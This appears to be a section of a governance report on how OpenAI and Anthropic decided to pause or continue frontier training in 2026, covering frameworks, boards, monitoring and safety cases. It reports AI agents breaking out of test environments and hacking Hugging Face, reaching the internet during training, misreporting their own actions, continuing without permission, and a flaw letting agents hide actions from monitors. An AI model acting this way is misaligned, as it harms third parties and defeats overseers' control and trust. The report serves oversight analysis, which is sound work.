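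OpenAI's reading of the High level has caused a dispute. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated the framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their published safety plans. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the safeguards in question applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy when it explains the risk from High cyber models, but it does not repeat the condition in the list of required safeguards. The watchdog's reading is closer to the wording, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

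### A framework overtaken by its models

The April 2025 framework contains no standard for Critical models. OpenAI had no such models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, then in development, might have Critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, it said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The title refers to a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI maintained that the changes were part of a wider tightening of its standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

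OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, made Astra the first model with a Critical rating. In an audit that month, Not For Private Gain (2026) objected that the framework had still not changed and that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have specified earlier. OpenAI can reply that it paused some work on Astra and described the required safeguards when it announced the rating. But some training continued in August, when Help Net Security reported that part of the Astra work already met OpenAI's new security standards and many other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI therefore did not fully halt development, although it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating.

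Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, defended the company's approach by saying that its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company can adapt flexible rules quickly to new evidence, but such rules give its directors less to enforce. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework since.

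The legal force of the Critical rule is also in doubt. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with SB 53 and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the two as complementary. The campaign Not For Private Gain calls the new document watered down, partly because it omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level. On the campaign's reading, OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it violates the new document, so it may face no such penalty for breaking its promise to halt development.

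### The stage reviews of November 2026

Two later OpenAI statements deal more directly with the period before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

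On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* went further and described a safety review as a requirement for advancing from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. A model would therefore need one review before employees start using it and another before customers do. Training takes place within the research stage, so both reviews come after at least some of it and do not by themselves decide whether a run may begin.

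The post also says that determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group "and overseen by" the SSC. It doesn't specify who chooses which cases go to the advisory group. If review is optional, a research team could decide that a model is safe enough for internal use, send the decision to nobody else, and still be following the rules. The April 2025 framework was firmer because it sent a report on every covered model to the advisory group.

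Grammatically, the same "may" could also apply to the SSC, which would make its oversight optional too. Even if the committee oversees every determination, it might do so by approving each one in advance or by reading a summary months later. Advance approval would give directors power over individual models, while a later summary would mostly let them improve the process for future ones.

### Independence and information

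Some critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 partly answers this criticism. He said that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. The campaign Not For Private Gain counts these as delays to releases, though the testimony it quotes does not identify the models or the reasons. The delays show that the committee can slow a launch, which is the power it most clearly has on paper.

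The foundation and the company also share most of their directors. When Not For Private Gain published its audit, Kolter was the only foundation director not also on the company's board. Directors who have approved a plan at the company may be reluctant to challenge it at the foundation. To guard against this, OpenAI had agreed to annual training on directors' duties, the mission-only rule for safety decisions, and a second foundation-only director by late October 2026.

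On 9 September, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the foundation's board and the SSC. He would satisfy the last condition if he stays off the company's board, but he did not address this in his announcement. He is unlikely to be a complacent member, since Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years, though he stressed how uncertain the figure was, and he listed slowing development among the steps companies could take on their own.

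A committee of part-time directors also depends on managers to tell it what is happening. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". California's memorandum does require the company to supply the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and gives the foundation's board the final word if the two disagree. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

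In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI (2023) had set up a dedicated team in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version assigns no task to a team of that name, so OpenAI could spread the work across the company without breaking the framework's terms. That change would give the SSC more reason to worry, because staff who test a model for danger may find it harder to report bad news if they answer to the people building it.

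Since November, OpenAI has had some outside help with testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If the assessors can report directly to the SSC, its members will no longer have to rely only on what managers choose to tell them.

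## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models, held back its largest planned RL run and scrapped a new model shortly before release. These decisions are the most direct public evidence of a company stopping its own training. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has described what it stopped in much more detail than who made the decisions.

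The measures covered different kinds of work. Several affected inference, which means running a model to produce answers or actions, as well as training.

| What stopped | How long | What OpenAI wanted done first |
|---|---|---|
| Inference in research clusters, where frontier models could run code or reach the internet through tools | From July, with workloads returning one by one | A safer setup for each workload |
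| RL training on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| Astra work that fell short of new security standards | From August, with no end date given at the time | A move to more secure environments |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | At most 11 days, ending on 1 October | A confirmed fix and more attack testing |
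| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Nothing, because OpenAI dropped this version |

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Until then, OpenAI's executives and directors did not know there was anything to stop, so they could not use whatever authority they had.

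OpenAI first paused inference on frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That probably interrupted some training too, since a model in a reinforcement learning run needs inference to attempt its tasks. OpenAI restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed changes first.

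On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development. Earlier that week, its technical staff had told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing testing while it upgraded security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI now required its strictest isolation for all work involving Astra. Work that already met this standard continued, while the rest waited to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment research first in the queue.

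OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause in the same 18 August post. It described the pause in the past tense, so outsiders learned of it only when it was over or nearly over. The pause covered RL training on "our latest models intended for deployment", wording that excludes pretraining and RL on models OpenAI did not plan to release.

OpenAI used the two weeks to red-team its own research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and to extend its monitoring. It had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Serious cases go to staff, who have 30 minutes to dismiss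 the alert or pause the activity. The system covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, a model line below Astra.

OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. It wanted to check how they behaved, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not check whether it had met this condition. *Path to Astra* later reported that the hold ended on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers within a week of the hold ending.

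Sam Altman explained the slowdown publicly on X, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' capabilities seemed to be "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He also told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intended. thezvi, who quotes the interview, suspects that this misalignment was the main reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's post partly supports him, since it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which making the test environment more secure would not have provided.

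### The September incident and the wider pause

On 20 September, an agent in an offline training exercise gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going, and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

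A month earlier, OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule for serious alerts. It is unclear from press accounts whether the rule covered this alert. If it did, the run continued for five times as long as the rule allowed. A reviewer who knew about the problem and could have stopped the run still needed to be sure that stopping it was right.

OpenAI went further than it had in August and said it would never resume training that model. The scoring system had already penalised the behaviour, so OpenAI could have argued that further penalties would eliminate it.

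The company then extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" involving its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of those models stopped, but if it also applies to training and evaluation, pretraining could have continued because it needs no tools. When OpenAI announced the restart, it mentioned only RL training and internal inference, which fits the second reading. The word "internal" also suggests that customers could use its released models throughout the pause.

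Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming. These conditions were more specific than the August condition about evidence of alignment. Teams of OpenAI's agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, its testing found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from the monitors. This finding does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

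OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. It seems to be counting from 20 September, when it stopped the affected run. The Associated Press reported the wider pause by 25 September, so the wider pause lasted between six and 11 days. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

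Public pressure may have contributed to the decision. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that news that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites came out shortly before the pause. OpenAI's explanation mentions only the 20 September incident, and its restart conditions follow from it.

One change remained in place after the pause. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI wrote that the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment and monitoring, was to train frontier models without live internet access.

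### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, during the wider pause, but it concerned the model's release and was separate from the pause. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not among those whose training it had paused. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model misreported its own actions, continued without permission and sometimes tried to use external tools that might be unsafe.

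Altman played down the decision, telling CNBC that it was in the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users, according to thezvi. In November, however, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra alongside its training pauses as an example of taking more time to meet safety standards. Both descriptions may be accurate, since customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the model, which makes the episode weaker evidence of restraint than withholding a model that customers would have liked.

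OpenAI also gave up fairly little by skipping the release, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and Astra 6.2 was on the market by late November. Jain's account does show that OpenAI's internal testers could report bad news late in the process and have executives act on it.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a dollar figure. The only figure it published is for monitoring, which adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. The percentage added to the cost of a whole run is smaller, because not all of the run's compute is monitored inference. If an RL run used $100 million of computing power to generate the model's attempts and $50 million to update its parameters, monitoring would add about $20 million to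 a total of $150 million, or 13%. eWeek reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

OpenAI may have kept using the chips assigned to the paused training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety, so the main loss was probably time.

A lab that pauses training loses time to rivals that keep going. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its August pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, Axios noted. OpenAI therefore slowed down on its own, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did pause some training soon afterwards, Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In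 a later post, Altman and Greg Brockman said that pausing training and evaluation had hurt OpenAI competitively, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which does not estimate by how much.

### Who made the decisions

The 18 August post is credited to "OpenAI" and uses "we" throughout. It mentions safety, security and research teams that can pause an activity in an emergency, but does not name who approved the two-week pause or the hold on the largest run. Altman publicly defended both decisions. On 20 September, staff stopped the affected run themselves, and OpenAI then said it had "decided" on the wider pause, without naming the people involved. Jain explained why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but did not publicly claim to have given the order.

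Altman and his senior executives most likely made the decision. The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI's leadership the final say on safeguards, and a two-week halt to RL training would disrupt product schedules across the company, so it is unlikely to have gone ahead without the chief executive's consent. Jakub Pachocki, who took over from Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, probably took part too. These are inferences from job descriptions, and no published account describes what Pachocki or Chen decided. Any recommendations the Safety Advisory Group made are not public either.

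No published source shows that the SSC or either of OpenAI's boards voted to pause training, to hold the largest run or to resume. This does not prove that the directors were passive, because boards rarely publish their minutes, and the SSC's two earlier requests to delay models became public only because Kolter testified in the Musk trial. The committee could have demanded the August pause in a private call, approved a plan that executives brought to it, or read about the plan afterwards.

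It seems more likely that managers led the decision to pause and that directors were informed or consulted. If directors had insisted on a pause, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because critics had complained for months that the foundation did not control the company, and state attorneys general were entitled to check. OpenAI did disclose some of the board's safety work, including that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

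The decision to restart would reveal more about the directors' power than the decision to pause. Staff have to stop a dangerous run within minutes, so nobody would expect a board vote first, but the September pause lasted long enough to convene a committee, show it the red-teaming results and ask for its consent. OpenAI has described the tests it ran before 1 October, but not who judged the results or whether anyone outside management could have blocked the restart.

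There is no public evidence that a government ordered any of these pauses. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards, but he announced the motion on 28 September, when the wider pause was already under way. OpenAI's legal duties also gave it little obvious reason to stop. Its framework for complying with California and EU law covers models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. A model still in an RL run does not clearly fall into either group.

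### Safety cases for training

In late September, OpenAI proposed using safety cases, a more formal way of deciding whether training should go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says a safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. People writing a safety case start with a broad claim, such as that a run will not harm anybody outside the company. They divide it into smaller claims, give evidence for each one and state their assumptions. A reviewer can then look for the weakest part, which is harder to do with a long list of test results.

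*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development. Training is harder to assess than deployment because an RL run keeps changing the model, so a safety case written on the first day no longer describes the model a month later. This may be why OpenAI's proposal refers to "continuing" a run. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the requirement as applying before a run starts or continues. OpenAI's own sentence is narrower, and read literally it would let the first stage of a run begin without a safety case.

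OpenAI was already using what it called a safety case when the September incident happened. It said the case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second held up better, because the monitors did raise an alert, but the run continued for hours. Because an alert alone does not stop a run, a good safety case would also have needed evidence that the automatic stop worked and that staff knew what to do if it failed.

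The September guidelines set out how a decision would be made:

1. The training team writes a case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
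4. Internal oversight bodies such as the SSC can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
5. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the case, they follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The leaders responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI said in September that it was implementing the guidelines, and in November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It has called a fully rigorous safety case an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

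The individual vetoes would be a real change from the Preparedness Framework, which lets executives overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Under the new guidelines, a single senior leader could block a run even if all the others wanted it. The decision would also come before training, or at least before the next part of it, whereas most of OpenAI's older rules concern deployment.

The reviewers are not independent of the company, though. All three are executives, and at least two work in research. The head of safety may not be very independent of research either. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a reorganisation in 2026 put the safety teams under Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Chen. A safety chief who vetoed a run might therefore be blocking their own boss's project. In his memo announcing the change, Chen wrote that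 OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that demands on safety were increasing.

The SSC would be able to read safety cases, but the guidelines do not list it among the bodies with a veto. The SSC's unpublished contract with the company may already give it one. Thezvi thinks the plan would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, but would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff so that the power was not limited to one level of management.

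The emergency rule also has a gap. OpenAI wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, but this would not have stopped the September run, which continued after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The 30-minute rule from August would have been more useful, provided staff followed it.

### Does self-restraint work?

Supporters of self-regulation can point out that OpenAI stopped valuable work without an order from anyone, while competitors kept training. The best example is the hold on Astra, which OpenAI imposed on preliminary evidence of the model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. During the September pause, OpenAI then found weaknesses it might have missed if it had kept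 training. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

A reply in the same thread objected that OpenAI had paused only some of its training, and only for two weeks. The objection about length is fair, since the two training pauses add up to at most 25 days. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial, and by that measure OpenAI took a modest risk of falling behind. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would hold back a promising model for half a year.

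Critics are also right that failures prompted most of the measures. OpenAI tightened its controls after July and judged by 28 August that it could proceed with its largest RL run. Just over three weeks later, another agent escaped, which casts doubt on the company's ability to decide when its own repairs are good enough. However, the September incident was much less harmful than the July attack, and OpenAI detected it the same day rather than a week later. The first pause may have made the second incident smaller without preventing it.

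David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, thinks the problem is how the company works between incidents. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he wrote that OpenAI moves straight from one launch to the next without the care he considers necessary. He wants AI companies to have several layers of protection, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI's defenders could say that its new combination of isolation, monitoring and alignment training is meant to provide this, but in September the access controls and the automatic stop failed during the same run.

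The underlying disagreement is about the burden of proof. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, describes OpenAI's position as assuming that RL must take place and then trying to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should train only if it can first guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems. Heelan's standard would have kept the frontier runs on hold after 1 October, because OpenAI's red-teaming could not guarantee that no route out remained. Applied literally, it would also stop nearly all training with tools. Thezvi takes a middle position and would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic.

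Outside checks could settle some of this, but they came late. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes. Frontier training had resumed three weeks before the report.

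## Anthropic's trust, its board and its Responsible Scaling Policy

Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic a year later. Like OpenAI's founders, they wanted a commercial company that investors could not fully control, but they gave a small group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the right to choose some of the directors rather than putting a nonprofit in charge. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) explains how Anthropic judges whether a model is safe enough to train further or release, and leaves those judgments mainly to executives.

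### How the trust works

Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust during a 2023 funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this stock lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so strong sales of a model or a delay to its release would not affect them financially.

The trust has five seats, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one vacancy in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman who joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security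 and is the newest trustee. Anthropic had also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but he is not on the October list.

Trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Fontaine joined. Managers can argue against a candidate, but neither they nor investors get a vote. This makes the trust hard for investors to take over, but it also means nobody can vote out trustees who do the job badly.

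The trustees gained the power to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They appointed Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, among others. In April 2026 they added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority of the board.

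The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves and can only choose directors who might do so (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's reading of the prospectus (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). They may advise the board and executives. Under the original design, Anthropic must also notify them of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. This would presumably include a merger but probably not a training run, because training models is part of Anthropic's everyday work.

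Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats, but Anthropic gave no percentages in its public description.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock-market debut, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little say in the company. Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock.

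| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of votes on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company formed by seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with restrictions on one seat | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters | No |
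| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The new Class F share gives Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The founders together own about 10% of the company, but this single share lets them outvote everyone else on general matters. They decide by majority how to use it, so any four of the seven can control the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are split the same way as those of Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

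Anthropic says it made the change because its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They can now turn down profitable work, or take risks that investors would dislike, without fearing that investors will replace the directors the founders elect. A revised prospectus kept the same division of power between the founders and the trust, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

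The trustees' majority on the board depends on a seat they do not fully control. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that they elect three of the seven directors, while shareholders, and so in practice the founders, elect another three. The trustees nominate the seventh director, but need the consent of the board's nominating committee to install or remove that person. According to the article, the founders are expected to control this committee. Head Topics is a news aggregator and a weak source for a legal detail, but thezvi also found in the prospectus that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest.

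If this is right, the trustees could not be sure of winning a dispute with the founders over a training run. If Amodei wanted to start a run that the trustees thought reckless, they could not forbid it, but they could urge the board to stop it and replace any of their own three directors who refused. The founders' three directors would presumably support Amodei, leaving the decision to the seventh director, who was acceptable to both sides when appointed. The trustees could not replace that director during the dispute unless the nominating committee agreed.

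Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules normally reserve this role for independent directors, but a company controlled by a single holder can claim an exemption. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's formal power has therefore helped an executive gain influence over board appointments.

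The founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Employees would vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. In 2023 the main danger to the trust was a supermajority of investors who wanted faster growth. If thezvi is right, the people best placed to overrule it now work at Anthropic. Many of them care about safety, but they also build the models that the trustees might want to stop.

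The trust will matter more once the founders have gone, because their controlling share will lapse while the trust keeps its own. Thezvi expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the trustees will have the most power after the most dangerous training decisions have been made.

### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

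Anthropic published the first version of its RSP in September 2023. It assigns models to AI Safety Levels, which are modeled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Under the policy, more capable models need stronger protection against misuse and theft.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of applying the policy, make most of these decisions. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Version 2.2 of the policy, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, gave each person or body the following role.

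| Who | Role in decisions about a model | Role in changing the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer whether the evidence and safeguards are good enough | Proposes changes |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive, approves relevant training and release decisions, and handles reports of violations | Proposes changes |
| Board | Receives the decision and the evidence before the company goes ahead | Approves changes |
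| Trust | Receives the same material as the board | Gives advice |

This process was better at informing directors than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which does not require executives to wait for the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's directors and trustees were to learn of a decision to continue training or release a model before the company acted on it. They would have had a chance to object, but the policy did not require their consent. The board could still have used its ordinary legal authority over the chief executive, which the trustees did not have.

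Amodei and Kaplan are not independent of each other, either. Both are founders who have a say over the Class F share and would lose standing and money if Anthropic fell far behind its competitors. Requiring both to sign therefore protects better against one person's error than against a mistaken belief the founders share.

The board now has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who was an official in Trump's first White House. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience in an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them. He also runs Novartis full-time. The committee would be the natural place to review a disputed run, but no published document gives it a veto over training.

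Anthropic's directors also have more freedom to approve a risky run than OpenAI's directors do. OpenAI's agreement with California allows its directors to consider only its mission on safety questions. Anthropic's directors have only the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation, so they could lawfully treat lost revenue as one reason to go ahead.

### The promise to pause

The original RSP committed Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Under version 2, if Anthropic had a model that needed better security than it could provide, staff would compare new models with it during pretraining. Once a new model became about as capable, they would pause its training until the security was ready. Few company policies have contained such a direct rule about training.

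Even then, Anthropic reserved the right to weaken its required safeguards if a competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. In that case, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made concern about competitors a central part of the policy rather than an exception. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe Anthropic's planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and how well it is controlling those dangers.

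Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the advanced models they need for safety research. The old policy also included some strong safeguards that no company could provide alone. Protecting a model from a determined foreign intelligence agency, for example, would probably require a government's help. Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral promises made little sense when competitors were advancing rapidly.

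The argument has some force, since a promise that Anthropic could not keep would have protected nobody. Critics reply that the promise was valuable because it applied when competition made pausing difficult. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing and hardly needs a rule requiring it. Chris Painter of METR also worried, in the same *TIME* article, that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

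Anthropic's own account of the competition suggests that the new condition will rarely apply. Amodei said in November that American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The policy will almost never require a pause unless a few months counts as a significant lead, in which case Anthropic might have to pause quite often. Executives will decide whether a lead is significant, and they have a strong commercial reason to decide that it isn't. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus describes AI that helps build better AI as the core of the company's business plan, and the company warns there that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

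The change also gives the best evidence of what Anthropic's board has done about pauses. Under the old version, the directors had to approve any amendment and the trustees had to be consulted. The directors must therefore have agreed to loosen the commitment, at a time when the trust had not yet appointed most of them. Anthropic has not published the trustees' advice. The directors may have accepted Anthropic's argument about competitors, so their approval does not show that they were careless, but it does show that a rule restricting executives holds only while the board is willing to keep it.

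Anthropic has continued to add rules since February, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. It has also slowed down when the RSP did not obviously require it to. Thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would not pace its development unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei postponed the next pretraining run on Anthropic's own initiative. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will make some sacrifice for safety, but they could have gone ahead with the run without breaking a promise.

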